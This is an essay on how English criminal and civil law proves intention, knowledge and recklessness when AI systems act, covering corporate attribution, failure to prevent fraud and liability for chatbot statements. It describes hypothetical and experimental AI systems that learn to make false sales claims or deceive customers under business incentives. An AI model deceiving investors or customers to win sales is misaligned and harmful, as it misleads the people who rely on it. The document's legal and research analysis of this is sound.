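# Proving intention, knowledge and other mental elements in law when AI systems are involved

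## The Law Commission's question and the states of mind the law requires

Most criminal offences require proof that the defendant did something the law forbids and had a particular state of mind at the time. Lawyers call that state of mind the mental element, or *mens rea*. It separates a thief from a guest who takes the wrong coat, and a lying witness from a mistaken one. Some civil claims, in which one private party sues another, also have a mental element. Proof becomes harder when an artificial intelligence (AI) system does the act, because every human involved may have been unaware of it.

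The Law Commission, the statutory body that reviews the law of England and Wales, raised this problem in July 2025 in a discussion paper, *AI and the Law*. The paper has some thirty pages, with little more than one on mental elements. The Commission kept it "intentionally high-level" and proposed no reforms. It wanted to start a discussion and find out which areas of law most need work. Its main worry is the liability gap, where no natural or legal person (a human or, for instance, a company) is liable for what an AI system did. The Commission did not claim that such gaps already exist. It also pointed out that a gap need not be a defect, since nobody is liable for plenty of harm under current law.

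The Commission has not taken up the question of mental elements since its discussion paper. The Law Commission's *Fourteenth Programme of Law Reform* (2025) went to Parliament that September with ten new projects. They include product liability and automated decisions by public bodies, but none covers AI and criminal states of mind. The omission is weak evidence of the Commissioners' priorities, because they had agreed the programme's terms in April, three months before the discussion paper came out. The criminal law projects in the *Annual Report 2025-26* (2026) were contempt of court, criminal appeals, homicide and evidence in sexual offence trials.

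The Law Commission's most closely related current work is a consultation on product liability, which opened on 8 October 2026 and runs to 14 January 2027. According to the *Product liability* project page, AI systems would count as products under a regime in which an injured consumer need not prove fault. That would make the mental element irrelevant to claims for injury or damaged property. The regime would not affect criminal law, and none of the key proposals covers investment losses, the harm in the Commission's main example.

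### Four states of mind

Intention usually means aim or purpose, but English courts interpret it slightly more broadly. Murder requires an intention to kill or to cause serious injury. In *R v Woollin* (1998), the House of Lords, then the highest court, allowed a jury to find intention where death or serious injury was a virtually certain result of the defendant's act and the defendant knew that. In financial law, section 90 of the Financial Services Act 2012 requires the prosecution to prove that the defendant intended to create a false impression about the market in investments or their price.

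Knowledge means, roughly, a correct belief held without serious doubt. The Law Commission illustrates it with perjury, the offence of lying on oath. In its paraphrase, the prosecution must prove that the witness knew the statement was false or "believed it not to be true". The Perjury Act 1911 is slightly wider, since it covers a statement that the witness "does not believe to be true". The difference could matter when a witness swears to an AI-drafted statement without reading it. The witness may have no belief about its contents either way, and the Act's wording seems to cover that.

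The Commission's civil example is knowing receipt, a claim against someone who received trust property knowing that it came from a breach of trust or of fiduciary duty (the duty of loyalty that trustees and company directors owe). If an AI system runs a firm's bank accounts and accepts money that a trustee has diverted, the claim depends on what a human at the firm knew about the money. The law has no single standard for "knowing", and courts are fairly flexible about it in these claims. In *BCCI v Akindele* (2000), the Court of Appeal asked whether the recipient's knowledge made it unconscionable to keep the benefit.

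English courts also treat wilful blindness as knowledge. A person is wilfully blind if they suspect the truth and avoid checking so as not to have the suspicion confirmed. In *Westminster City Council v Croyalgrange* (1986) the House of Lords accepted that a court may infer knowledge from such conduct. Carelessness is not enough, so a manager who never thought to ask is not wilfully blind, even if failing to ask was very foolish.

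Recklessness means being aware of a risk and unreasonably taking it. The leading case, *R v G* (2003), concerned two boys aged eleven and twelve who set light to newspapers behind a shop and left, expecting the fire to go out. It spread and did about £1 million of damage. A jury convicted them of arson under a test of whether the risk would have been obvious to a reasonable adult. The House of Lords quashed the convictions and held that the defendant must actually have been aware of the risk, and that taking it must have been unreasonable in the circumstances the defendant knew of. Someone who never thinks of an obvious risk may therefore be negligent without being reckless.

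Theft requires dishonesty, and so does the offence of concealing material facts from investors. Dishonesty depends on both the defendant's state of mind and social standards. In *Ivey v Genting* (2017), a professional gambler sued a casino for £7.7 million in winnings. He had induced the croupier to turn certain cards so that he could identify them by tiny differences on their backs, and he sincerely regarded this as fair play. The Supreme Court held that a court must find out what the person knew or believed about the facts, then decide whether the conduct was dishonest by the standards of ordinary decent people. The gambler's own opinion of his method did not count, and the claim failed. *Ivey* was a civil case, but the Court of Appeal confirmed in *R v Barton and Booth* (2020) that criminal courts must use the same test.

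In each case the state of mind must be that of a person. The Law Commission says the question is "not whether the AI system had the requisite knowledge". An AI system has no legal personality, so it cannot be a defendant. A company can, but the law generally attributes a human's state of mind to it. A log may prove that the system had the correct figures when it sent out false ones. This is evidence of what a human would have learned by looking, but it does not alone prove that anybody knew the figures were false.

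### The investor example

The Law Commission illustrates the problem using section 89 of the Financial Services Act. This section makes it an offence to make misleading statements to investors, with a penalty of up to ten years in prison. In the Commission's example, a company uses an advanced AI system to handle all communications with investors and potential investors. The system adapts to results and learns that investors are more likely to sign when it makes false statements about the company's products. It writes and sends the messages itself. No employee checks them, so none knows that they are false.

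Section 89 has two mental elements. First, the defendant must know that the statement is false or misleading in a material respect, or be reckless as to whether it is. Second, the defendant must intend to induce someone to enter into an investment agreement, or be reckless as to whether the statement may do that. A prosecutor should have little trouble proving the second element if the company set the system up to win investors. The case may fail on the first, even if one assumes, as the Commission does, that the company "made" the statements.

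Knowledge is hard to prove because nobody read the messages. The Commission sees two obstacles to proving recklessness. First, the company knew that the system was making statements, but "was not aware it was making any particular statement". Second, the company may not have foreseen the risk of falsehood, or may have thought it so remote, given how the system had been developed and tested, that running it seemed reasonable. If neither knowledge nor recklessness can be proved, there is no offence, even though investors have signed agreements relying on false statements.

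The point about particular statements is weaker than it looks, because recklessness requires awareness of a risk, and a person can be aware that some of tomorrow's messages will be false without having any one message in mind. Someone who drops bricks off a motorway bridge with their eyes shut is reckless about whichever car they hit. The definition that the House of Lords adopted in *R v G* covers awareness of a risk that a circumstance "exists or will exist", so it applies to sentences the system has not yet written. Accomplices, similarly, need not know every detail of the crime. In *DPP for Northern Ireland v Maxwell* (1978), a driver who guided terrorists to a pub without knowing what kind of attack they planned was guilty because the bombing was among the crimes he had contemplated.

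A defendant could reply that section 89 applies to a person who makes a false statement "being reckless as to whether it is" false, and that "it" means a single statement. On this narrow interpretation, nobody can be reckless about the truth of a sentence they do not know exists. Courts sometimes resolve a real doubt in a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. But this interpretation would benefit the companies that read the least of what is stated in their name, and it is hard to see why Parliament would have wanted that.

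The Commission's other obstacle is more serious. Under *R v G*, a prosecutor must prove beyond reasonable doubt that someone was actually aware of the risk and that taking it was unreasonable. Reasonableness depends on how likely false statements were, how much investors stood to lose, and how difficult it would have been to check. Reading a sample of outgoing investor messages is not difficult. Elsewhere in the same paper, the Commission takes a hard line on lawyers who cite cases invented by an AI system, because such inventions are well known and checking a citation is not difficult either.

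### Changing the facts

Suppose a sales director decides whether to use the system, and the law treats the director's state of mind as the company's, which it often would not. Much then depends on what the director had been told.

The prosecution's case is weakest if there was no warning. If the system passed sensible tests and the director knew only that AI systems sometimes get things wrong, the director lacked knowledge, and was not wilfully blind because there was no specific suspicion to avoid confirming. Recklessness is arguable. The director need not have foreseen that the system would *learn* to mislead, since the offence concerns whether a statement is false, not how it came to be false. Awareness of ordinary error may therefore satisfy the first half of the test. The second half, whether the risk was unreasonable, depends on the precautions. A firm has a good answer if it samples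 messages and corrects mistakes, but a poor one if it lets the system describe investments for a year without checking.

If a test report shows that the system overstated returns in three of a hundred trial conversations, and the director reads it and launches anyway, awareness of the risk is no longer in doubt. The question is then what the director did about it. The launch would probably be reasonable if the system was retrained and a second test found no overstatements, but probably not if the director did nothing. If the director never opened the report, *R v G* protects a director who simply overlooked it, but not one who guessed what it contained and left it unopened for that reason, which is wilful blindness.

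An ignored complaint brings the case closer to actual knowledge. Suppose an investor complains that the system promised a guaranteed return on a product that has no guarantee. If the director checks, finds that the same sentence goes to every customer and lets it continue, the director knows that each later message is false. A director who refuses to open the records for fear of what is in them is wilfully blind. There is at least a strong case that one who reads the complaint and takes no interest is reckless. None of this applies to messages sent before the complaint arrived, because the state of mind has to exist at the time of the act. Section 89 also covers dishonestly concealing material facts, a third route to the offence that the Commission does not explore in its example. A director who learns that existing investors were misled, and keeps quiet to hold on to their business, may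 commit the offence this way.

Finally, the director might have told the system to sell at any cost. That instruction clearly shows an intention to induce, but it does not alone prove knowledge that any statement was false, because the director may have meant long hours and steep discounts. A jury could still infer that the director saw lying as a likely means and accepted that risk, for which there is no good reason. An express order to lie is simpler, because the director has chosen the falsehood and is only using the system to deliver it.

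### Experiments on selling and false claims

A company that had no warning will want to argue that nobody could have expected a sales system to start making things up. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 bear on that argument. In the best known, *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches for electronics sold on Amazon. Simulated customers chose between pairs of pitches, and the researchers trained the models on the winning pitches. In one version, they also trained the models to predict the customers' comments. Another model then compared new pitches with the real product descriptions and flagged misrepresentations.

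False claims rose from a low base in all four sales comparisons. With training on comments, the share of Llama's pitches containing a misrepresentation rose from 2.28% to 2.60%. Qwen's rose from 0.91% to 1.27% with comments and 1.43% without. In one case, the trained model described a watch case as silicone, although silicone was not in the product description. El and Zou summarise the sales result as a 6.3% gain in sales alongside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. The 14.0% is a relative increase, equal to about a third of a percentage point, and the two figures come from different training methods. Higher sales do not fully explain the false claims, since Qwen's rose by more than half when it was trained without comments, while its sales hardly changed. Llama's sales did improve, as human participants preferred the trained model's text in 520 of 925 comparisons.

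For section 89, the starting rate matters more than the increase. At Llama's rates, a firm sending 10,000 pitches would make about 228 misrepresentations before any training on sales and about 260 after it. The models also made false claims even though the researchers had told them to stay truthful, so a prompt instruction to be honest is weak evidence that a deployer dealt with the risk.

These models were small, and inventing a material is closer to a careless error than to a lie. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), researchers at four American universities tried to separate errors from lies. They tested eighteen models, including leading commercial ones, as customer-service agents in 112 cases about matters such as refunds, insurance claims and debt collection. Each model first answered a neutral question about what the customer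 was entitled to. The researchers then gave it a private business reason to deny the claim, without telling it to lie. They scored a conversation for deception only if the customer was owed something and the model had answered the first question correctly. Some models rarely made false claims under that incentive, while others did so across several kinds of business. Explicit instructions to deceive raised the rate substantially for most models.

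The same researchers also rewarded models for outcomes that suited the business, and found no increase in false claims beyond noise. This is in tension with El and Zou's result, as is a finding in *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026), which simulated competing AI sellers. Sellers whose revenue had been falling for three days were no more likely to send misleading messages (odds ratio 0.85, where 1 means no difference). But the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.28 to 2.45, so the study could have missed a doubling of the odds.

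On this evidence, a deployer can hardly call false sales claims unforeseeable, though it can fairly say that the risk varies a great deal between models and that it chose and tested a good one. But *R v G* requires awareness of the risk, not just foreseeability. A published experiment does not by itself make a sales director aware of the risk, but it gives a jury some reason to doubt a director in the AI business who claims never to have thought of it. A director whose own staff had circulated the findings would find it much harder to deny awareness.

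Experiments can also help show whether taking the risk was reasonable, by showing what precautions were available. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) simulated an online market in which AI sellers could pass off counterfeit goods. Adding a warrant, a form of guarantee behind the seller's claims, to ordinary reputation scores brought deception close to zero when sellers faced higher platform fees or financial distress. It worked less well when the pressure fell directly on profit margins. In all three conditions, sellers as a group earned more with the warrant, so a company would find it harder to argue that it left out a comparable safeguard because it was too expensive.

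## How a company comes to know or intend something

The sales director's state of mind counts against the company only if the law treats it as the company's own. English criminal law has two rules of attribution for an offence like section 89, one made by judges and one by Parliament. A company can also commit a separate offence, failure to prevent fraud, without having a guilty mind itself. These details, which the Law Commission left to two endnotes, largely determine whether the company in its example could be convicted.

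### The directing mind

Under the identification doctrine, a company has a guilty mind only if someone who is its "directing mind and will" has one. The leading case is *Tesco Supermarkets v Nattrass* (1971). A Tesco store advertised washing powder at a reduced price, ran out of the cheaper packets and charged a customer the full price. The store manager had failed to check the shelves. Tesco had a defence if it had taken all reasonable precautions and the offence was the fault of "another person". The House of Lords held that the manager was another person. Only the board, the managing director and perhaps a few others acting with the board's full delegated authority counted as Tesco itself, so the company was not guilty.

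The doctrine favours large companies, where the people who take most decisions work far below the board. Jeremy Horder's *Corporate Criminal Liability under the Crime and Policing Bill 2025* (2025) describes it as limited, in effect, to crimes by directors acting within their authority. Even a director's state of mind may not count as the company's. The Serious Fraud Office prosecuted Barclays over the terms on which it raised money from Qatar in 2008, and in 2018 the High Court refused to revive the case after a lower court had dismissed it. The chief executive and finance director both sat on the board, but they were not the bank's directing mind for that deal because they lacked full authority over it.

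In the investor example, the doctrine would produce different results for a small firm and a listed company, even if their conduct was the same. If the owner of a five-person firm reads the test report and launches the system anyway, the owner's state of mind counts as the firm's. At a listed company, the person who reads the report is more likely to be a sales director who answers to the board. The board may have approved "an AI system for investor relations" without seeing any test results, in which case the company counts as knowing very little.

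The Privy Council, a court of senior British judges that then heard appeals from New Zealand, took a more flexible approach in *Meridian Global Funds Management Asia v Securities Commission* (1995). Two investment managers secretly used Meridian's funds to buy a large stake in a New Zealand company. New Zealand law required substantial shareholders to disclose their holdings as soon as they knew of them, but Meridian's board did not know about the stake. The court held that Meridian knew because its chief investment officer knew. Lord Hoffmann said that a court should ask whose knowledge was meant to count under the particular rule. If only the board's knowledge counted, a company could delay disclosure by having a board that paid little attention to its investment managers.

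That reasoning fits section 89 rather well. Companies usually communicate with investors through staff below board level, and a rule that counted only the board's knowledge would reward boards for staying ignorant. But English criminal courts have been reluctant to use *Meridian* to widen liability for serious offences. In *R v St Regis Paper Company* (2011), a technical manager at a paper mill deliberately falsified pollution records, and the Court of Appeal refused to treat his intention as the company's. A more basic difficulty is that *Meridian* allows a court to look further down the company for someone who knew, but in the Law Commission's example nobody at any level knew the messages were false.

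### Adding up what employees know

Several employees may each know something relevant. Suppose an engineer knows that the system overstated returns in tests, a compliance officer knows that nobody reads its messages, and a product manager knows that investors are signing up unusually fast. A single person who knew all three facts would probably be aware of a serious risk of false statements.

English law does not generally allow a prosecutor to add these fragments together. In *Armstrong v Strain* (1952), a civil case, an estate agent recommended a bungalow to its buyers without knowing of defects that the owner knew about. The Court of Appeal refused to combine the owner's knowledge with the agent's statement to establish fraud, because neither man had been dishonest. The criminal courts took a similar view after the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized in 1987, killing 193 people.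 In *R v HM Coroner for East Kent, ex parte Spooner* (1987), Lord Justice Bingham rejected the idea that several people's failings could together amount to manslaughter by the company.

Some American courts have been more willing to combine what different employees knew. In *United States v Bank of New England* (1987), a customer repeatedly withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by presenting several smaller cheques at once, and the bank failed to report the withdrawals. The appeal court approved a jury instruction that the bank knew the sum of what its employees knew. But in *United States v Science Applications International Corporation* (2010), another federal appeal court refused to let a jury combine employees' innocent knowledge to find that a company had knowingly made false claims for government money.

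The objection to aggregation is that it can turn poor communication into guilty knowledge. A company whose engineer never speaks to its compliance officer may be badly run, but that is closer to negligence than to recklessness. An English prosecutor would therefore look for a point when one person received all the relevant information, perhaps in a launch meeting or an email to the sales director. If that person was senior enough, the prosecutor would not need to rely on aggregation.

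### The senior manager rule

Parliament has made the "senior enough" requirement much easier to satisfy. Section 196 of the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 introduced the senior manager rule for a list of economic crimes on 26 December 2023. The list included section 89, so the important change for the investor example came in 2023. Section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 replaced section 196 on 29 June 2026 and extended the rule to every offence.

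Under section 250, if a senior manager commits an offence while acting within the actual or apparent scope of their authority, the organisation commits it too. A senior manager is an individual who plays a significant role in deciding how the whole or a substantial part of the organisation's activities are to be managed or organised, or in actually managing or organising them. A person's job title does not determine whether they are a senior manager. Osborne Clarke's *UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 widens corporate criminal liability to all offences* (2026) advises companies that the test is real influence over decisions.

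A sales director in charge of all dealings with investors at an investment firm would probably qualify. The same job at a large bank might cover only one small product line, so it might not meet the "substantial part" requirement. A head of data science who chose the system's training data might also qualify if the system ran enough of the business. The AI system itself could not qualify, however much of the business it ran, because an "individual" in a statute is a human being.

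Section 250 attributes a crime to the company only when a senior manager has committed it, so the prosecutor must still prove that one senior manager had the whole mental element. If the sales director had no warning, the section does not help the prosecutor. It also does not allow aggregation, which would combine the conduct and knowledge of different managers. If one senior manager read the test report and another approved the launch without seeing it, there may be no offence by either of them to attribute to the company.

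The Law Commission's example assumes that the *company* "made" the statements and does not consider whether a manager did. Under the senior manager rule, the *manager* must have committed the offence, and section 89 applies to a person who makes a statement. A prosecutor could argue that a director who sets a system to write to investors makes its statements through it, just as a person who programs a machine to send letters makes the statements in them. That seems right if the director ordered the system to lie, but the argument is harder to make about a manager who approved the system's budget and had no part in what it wrote.

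Hargreaves (2026) points out in *Section 250* that when a manager has committed the offence, the company has no defence of reasonable procedures, however good its compliance system. Suppose the board had ordered that a human must check every message, and the sales director secretly switched the checks off. The government explained the 2023 rule as requiring only that a manager's act be of a type the manager was authorised to do. Writing to investors is such an act, so the company could be guilty of an offence that its board had tried to prevent.

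Horder criticises this result. Apparent authority comes from contract law, where it protects outsiders who reasonably trusted an agent, and he sees no reason why their expectations should decide whether a company is guilty of a crime. He argues that where a manager disobeys instructions, a charge of failing to prevent the offence would be fairer, because the court could consider what the company had done to prevent it. Horder thought in 2025 that the clause might be a placeholder awaiting amendment, but it passed through Parliament "completely unchanged", according to Slaughter and May's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026).

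### Failure to prevent fraud

Under section 199 of the UK's Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023, in force since 1 September 2025, a large organisation is guilty of an offence if a person associated with it commits a listed fraud offence intending to benefit the organisation or, in some cases, its clients. The prosecutor need not show that any senior manager knew about the fraud. An organisation is large if it met at least two of three conditions in the previous financial year: turnover above £36 million, a balance sheet total above £18 million, and more than 250 employees. A firm that replaced most of its staff with AI agents could still be large because of its turnover and balance sheet.

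Section 89, which covers misleading statements to investors, is not a listed offence. Schedule 13 to the Act, as it stood in May 2024, includes fraud, false accounting, false statements by company directors and fraudulent trading, but not section 89. The list in the Home Office's official guidance, *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023* (2024), also omits it. Parliament did include section 89, the offence in the Law Commission's example, in the same Act's list for the senior manager rule.

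The prosecutor would have to rely on fraud by false representation instead. A person commits this offence by dishonestly making a statement that they know is, or *might be*, untrue or misleading, intending to make a gain or cause a loss. The words "might be" bring the offence close to recklessness, and WilmerHale's *How AI use can increase failure to prevent fraud risk* (2026) argues that they could cover an employee who approves AI-written text without checking it. If the employee understood the system's limitations, saw a real risk that the statement was misleading and chose not to check, a court might find that the employee knew it might be untrue. The prosecutor would still have to prove dishonesty separately.

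In WilmerHale's example, a finance director approves an AI-drafted announcement that a contract has been signed, while knowing that negotiations are still going on. The case is easy because the director knows the fact that makes the announcement false, and it would be much the same if a junior colleague had written the draft. The use of AI matters more to the evidence, because the company may have kept the director's prompts, and a request for "a positive investor update" could help show what the director wanted.

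An AI system cannot be the "associated person". The Act covers employees, agents, subsidiaries and any other person who performs services for or on behalf of the organisation. The phrase "performs services" fits an AI sales system quite well, but the system is not a "person", which in a statute means a human or a body such as a company. Even if a court read the word more broadly, the associate must also commit a fraud offence, which a system without legal personality cannot do.

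The company that supplies the system is a legal person, so it might be an associate. The Home Office distinguishes between providing services *to* an organisation, which does not create an association, and providing them *for or on its behalf*. A supplier that licenses software is probably in the first group, while one that runs the company's investor communications under contract is probably in the second. The prosecutor must then prove that the supplier, or someone working for it who also counts as an associate, committed fraud. But the supplier's engineers may know no more about the messages than the sales director does.

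An example in the Home Office guidance shows how much an organisation's liability depends on a human's knowledge. An investment fund promotes a "sustainable" timber company whose environmental record is invented. The associated person is the member of staff who knowingly put the false information in the brochures. If an adaptive system had invented the record and written the brochures, and no one had read them, nobody would fill that role. The organisation would then not need its defence, which requires it to prove, on the balance of probabilities, that it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud or that it was reasonable to have none. The Home Office warns that it will rarely be reasonable to have done no risk assessment.

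This gives companies an awkward incentive to stop having an employee approve each message, because the prosecutor could point to that employee as an associate who may have been dishonest. The incentive is limited, because somebody has to decide to remove the check. An employee who removes it expecting false messages to follow, and wanting the sales, may be committing fraud through the system. But if the employee removes it to save money, with no thought of fraud, the prosecutor has a much weaker case.

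### Finding a state of mind in the company's systems

The approaches described so far all depend on finding a human with a guilty mind. Elise Bant, a law professor at the University of Western Australia, argues that courts should look at how the company is organised instead. Under her theory, systems intentionality, a company's systems, policies and practices embody its state of mind. Suppose a bank's software deducts fees for financial advice every month without checking whether the customer received any. No employee has to intend each wrongful charge. On Bant's view, a court can infer what the bank intends from how the system works, what it predictably produces and whether the bank keeps using it. She also holds that the bank knows whatever it must know for the system to work.

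The theory has had some influence in Australia. In *Productivity Partners v ACCC* (2024), a training college had removed safeguards from its enrolment process, including a check on whether students were genuinely engaged with their courses. Many students who never took part were left with government loan debts. The High Court of Australia upheld a finding of unconscionable conduct, and Justice Edelman drew on Bant's work in a separate judgment. This is limited support, because the court as a whole did not adopt her theory as a general test, and the consumer law expressly covers a "system of conduct" and does not require proof of intention. A separate rule in Australian federal criminal law partly resembles the theory. It allows a prosecutor to prove a company's intention, knowledge or recklessness from a corporate culture that encouraged or tolerated the offence.

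An adaptive sales system is a difficult case for Bant, because nobody designed it to lie. A defendant would say that the company adopted a system for winning investors and that the false statements were a malfunction. Bant's supporters could reply that the relevant system includes the software, the decision to reward it for signatures, the absence of any check on truth and the company's response to complaints. The malfunction argument becomes less convincing if the false statements continue for a year and the company changes nothing.

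The reply works better for persistent falsehoods than for the first few, and its strength also depends on how often they occur. At rates as low as those El and Zou found, it would be odd to infer that a company *intended* to mislead, though leaving the errors uncorrected might show recklessness. Critics can also object that the theory punishes bad design and calls it a mental state, since a careless company and a reckless one may have equally poor checks. A court using Bant's approach can still tell them apart if it requires evidence that warnings entered the company's systems and that those systems were set up to ignore them.

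In *The Extended Corporate Mind* (2020), Mihailis Diamantis, a law professor at the University of Iowa, argues that an AI system can be part of a company's mind. He draws on the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, who imagined a man named Otto with a failing memory. Otto writes addresses in a notebook and consults it as automatically as other people consult their memories. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook is part of his mind, so he believes what is written there even before he looks it up. Diamantis argues that a company can rely on its algorithms in the same way, so the law should sometimes treat the company as knowing what is on its servers and intending what its automated systems decide.

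Diamantis's proposal would cover the investor example more directly than Bant's theory. If the system held the correct figures and sent out false ones because they won more signatures, the company would have known the truth and intended to mislead, even though no employee did. Diamantis's main argument is that without a rule like this, companies would have an incentive to move decisions from employees to algorithms to escape liability.

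One objection is that Otto reads his notebook and trusts what he finds, whereas nobody at the company ever consulted what the sales system had learned. A supporter could answer that acting on the system's output without checking it is a rather complete form of trust. This answer is persuasive for the messages, which the company allowed to go out in its name, but weaker for everything else on the servers. If a company knew every record it stored, it would know almost everything, including the complaint that its spam filter deleted. The rule would therefore have to cover only information that the system used in the decision at issue.

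It may also be unclear whether the system "knew" anything. A language model can state a false return because it confused two products, even if the right figure is in its files. Investigators could ask the system a neutral question, as the researchers did with the customer-service agents, but the answer would be indirect evidence, especially if the system had adapted since it sent the messages.

The hardest objection concerns blame. For crimes that require fault, Horder argues that a company deserves to be labelled criminal only when the wrongdoer used a corporate position to further the company's ends. A system that lies to win investors does further those ends. But Horder has in mind a person who commits a "free, deliberate and informed act", and it is doubtful that an AI system can. Diamantis can reply that the company is the defendant, and that the law already punishes companies although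 they have no minds. Even so, the public would understand a conviction under section 89 to mean that the company deceived investors knowingly or recklessly. Many people would think that untrue if everyone at the company had taken sensible precautions and been surprised by the result.

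## False statements and contracts made by AI agents

An investor misled by an AI system may care more about getting their money back than about a conviction. English private law offers several claims for false statements, some of which don't require a guilty mind. Each still requires the defendant to have made the statement, so a court must decide whether an AI system's words count as those of the defendant company.

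### Whose statement it is

The fullest English treatment of that question is the *Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms*, which the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published on 7 July 2026. The Taskforce is an industry-led group backed by the Ministry of Justice and chaired by Sir Geoffrey Vos, who as Master of the Rolls is the senior civil judge in England and Wales. Lavy, Munden and colleagues, the barristers who drafted the Statement, confined it to "non-deliberate" harm under private law, so it does not cover crime. It does not bind any court, though judges may well follow it. Whittaker, who sat on the Statement's expert group, notes in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that courts have widely cited the Taskforce's earlier statement on cryptoassets.

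Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that there is no English authority on whether an AI system can make a statement "on behalf of" a person. The law of agency concerns one person acting for another, and an AI system is not a person. For the same reason, a company cannot be vicariously liable for the system in the way an employer is for an employee's wrongs. The Taskforce therefore looks at what the company did. The company may be responsible for a chatbot's answer if it holds the chatbot out as communicating for it, states or implies that the chatbot's answers are correct, or adopts the answer.

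Holding out should cover the ordinary customer-service chatbot. A business may imply that it has authorised whatever customers find on its website. Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* reports the Taskforce's view that a court would probably treat the chatbot's statements as the business's own. Adoption would cover a financial adviser who copies an AI-written answer into a letter to a client. But an adviser who forwards the answer as AI output, without any knowledge or belief about it, probably takes no responsibility for its accuracy.

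The Taskforce was more hesitant about autonomous tools in its January 2026 draft. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement on liability*, it thought that using such a tool might be more like passing on another person's information. That analogy seems strained when a bank's chatbot answers questions about the bank's own accounts, because no outsider supplied the answer and a customer would naturally take it as coming from the bank.

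In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian case, the airline's chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about claiming a bereavement discount after travelling. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal instead held the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether on a fixed page or from a chatbot. The award was only about C$650, and Wong, in *Chatbots duty of care*, notes that the tribunal cited no authority for the duty of care it found. An English court could easily reach the same result, but the tribunal's reasoning would give it little help.

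The developer of the underlying model is in a different position from the deployer. According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, the Taskforce thinks a court is unlikely to regard a developer as "making a statement" to the chatbot's users.

### A promise that an investment is safe

Suppose an investment firm sells its own bond fund on its website. A customer asks the firm's chatbot about the risks, and it replies that the fund "cannot lose money". The customer invests £20,000 and the fund falls by a fifth. Everyone at the firm knows that bond funds can fall, but nobody saw the chatbot's answer. The manager who launched the chatbot had tested it on a list of common questions and found nothing like this. Because the firm presented the chatbot as its own assistant, we can assume that the statement was the firm's.

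The most serious civil claim is deceit. In the leading case, *Derry v Peek* (1889), a tramway company's prospectus stated that it had the right to use steam power. The company needed the Board of Trade's consent, which the directors thought was a formality, but the Board largely refused it. An investor sued the directors and lost, because they had honestly believed what they wrote. The House of Lords held that fraud requires a false statement made knowingly, without belief in its truth, or recklessly, not caring whether it is true or false. Recklessness here differs slightly from criminal recklessness, because a person who does not care whether a statement is true has no real belief in it.

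Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) reports that the Taskforce limits deceit to cases where the chatbot's developer or user meant it to give a false answer, or was reckless about whether the answer was true. The developer or user must also have intended someone to believe the answer. This test is narrower than a literal reading of "without belief in its truth", which would make unread chatbot answers extremely dangerous for companies, since nobody believes a statement they do not know about. A&O Shearman add that no human needs to have reviewed the particular answer if humans were sufficiently involved in the chatbot's parameters, objectives or deployment.

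This is a sensible middle course. On this view, a claim in deceit should not fail just because the company was unaware of the particular statement, as the Law Commission worries it might. But if a manager has tested a chatbot and trusts its answers, that general honest belief should be enough to rule out fraud.

The customer's claim in deceit would therefore probably fail. The firm's staff knew the truth about the fund but did not know that the chatbot was misdescribing it, and *Armstrong v Strain* is authority against combining innocent people's knowledge with someone else's statement. The result would change if the manager had found the same answer in last month's records and left the chatbot running because sales were good. The customer could then hold the firm liable more easily than a prosecutor could, because an employer is vicariously liable for deceit committed by any employee, even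 a junior one, acting within the scope of the job.

A prosecutor would consider charging fraud by false representation under section 2 of the Fraud Act 2006. Unlike deceit, the offence is complete even if nobody believes the statement. The section deals with machines mainly as recipients, so a lie typed into an automated system can count as a representation even if no human reads it. Parliament made no equivalent provision for a lie that a machine generates.

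The prosecutor need only prove that the defendant knew the statement *might be* untrue, but in *R v Augunas* (2013) the Court of Appeal held that the defendant must actually have known this, and that it is not enough that a reasonable person would have realised it. But almost everyone who runs a chatbot knows that any answer might be wrong. If that general knowledge is enough, courts will have to rely on the dishonesty requirement to distinguish careful deployers from fraudulent ones. A jury would be unlikely to think the manager dishonest for launching a chatbot that had passed its tests, but might well convict a manager who kept a false answer because it sold the fund.

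A customer claiming negligent misstatement must prove that the firm owed a duty of care, that it was careless, and that the customer reasonably relied on the answer and lost money as a result. The customer need not prove that the firm was dishonest or knew the answer was false. The duty depends on whether the firm assumed responsibility to an identifiable person or group. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer report that visitors to a website can be such a group, even if the defendant knows nothing about the individual user or the exact answer.

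The Taskforce suggests that courts should judge carelessness mainly by human decisions about design, testing and deployment, and less by the output itself. This helps the customer considerably, because they can ask whether a competent firm would have tested questions about losses before launch. Risk is one of the first things investors ask about, so leaving it out of the tests would look careless. If the manager had tested many versions of the question and monitored the answers after launch, the firm might have a good defence.

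The firm would also point to any warning beside the chat window. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin (2026), in *New tech, old law part 2*, advise companies to make clear that a chatbot uses AI, that its answers may be inaccurate and that its views are not the company's. Wong doubts that a general disclaimer could remove the duty altogether, since it would be odd if a human who gave detailed advice for a fee could escape the duty so easily. English statutes also allow courts to disregard unfair exclusions of liability. In a fraud case, a firm that warns customers about false answers can hardly deny knowing that an answer might be false, although its openness is some evidence of honesty.

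The customer's best claim is under section 2(1) of the Misrepresentation Act 1967, which applies when a false statement of fact leads someone into a contract with the party that made the statement. The defendant is liable unless it proves that it had reasonable grounds to believe the statement and did believe it until the contract was made, so the customer does not have to prove carelessness. In *Howard Marine v Ogden* (1978), a manager relied on an error in Lloyd's Register and overstated how much two barges could carry, although he had seen the right figure in the ships' own documents. The Court of Appeal held the owners liable because they could not prove that he had reasonable grounds for his belief.

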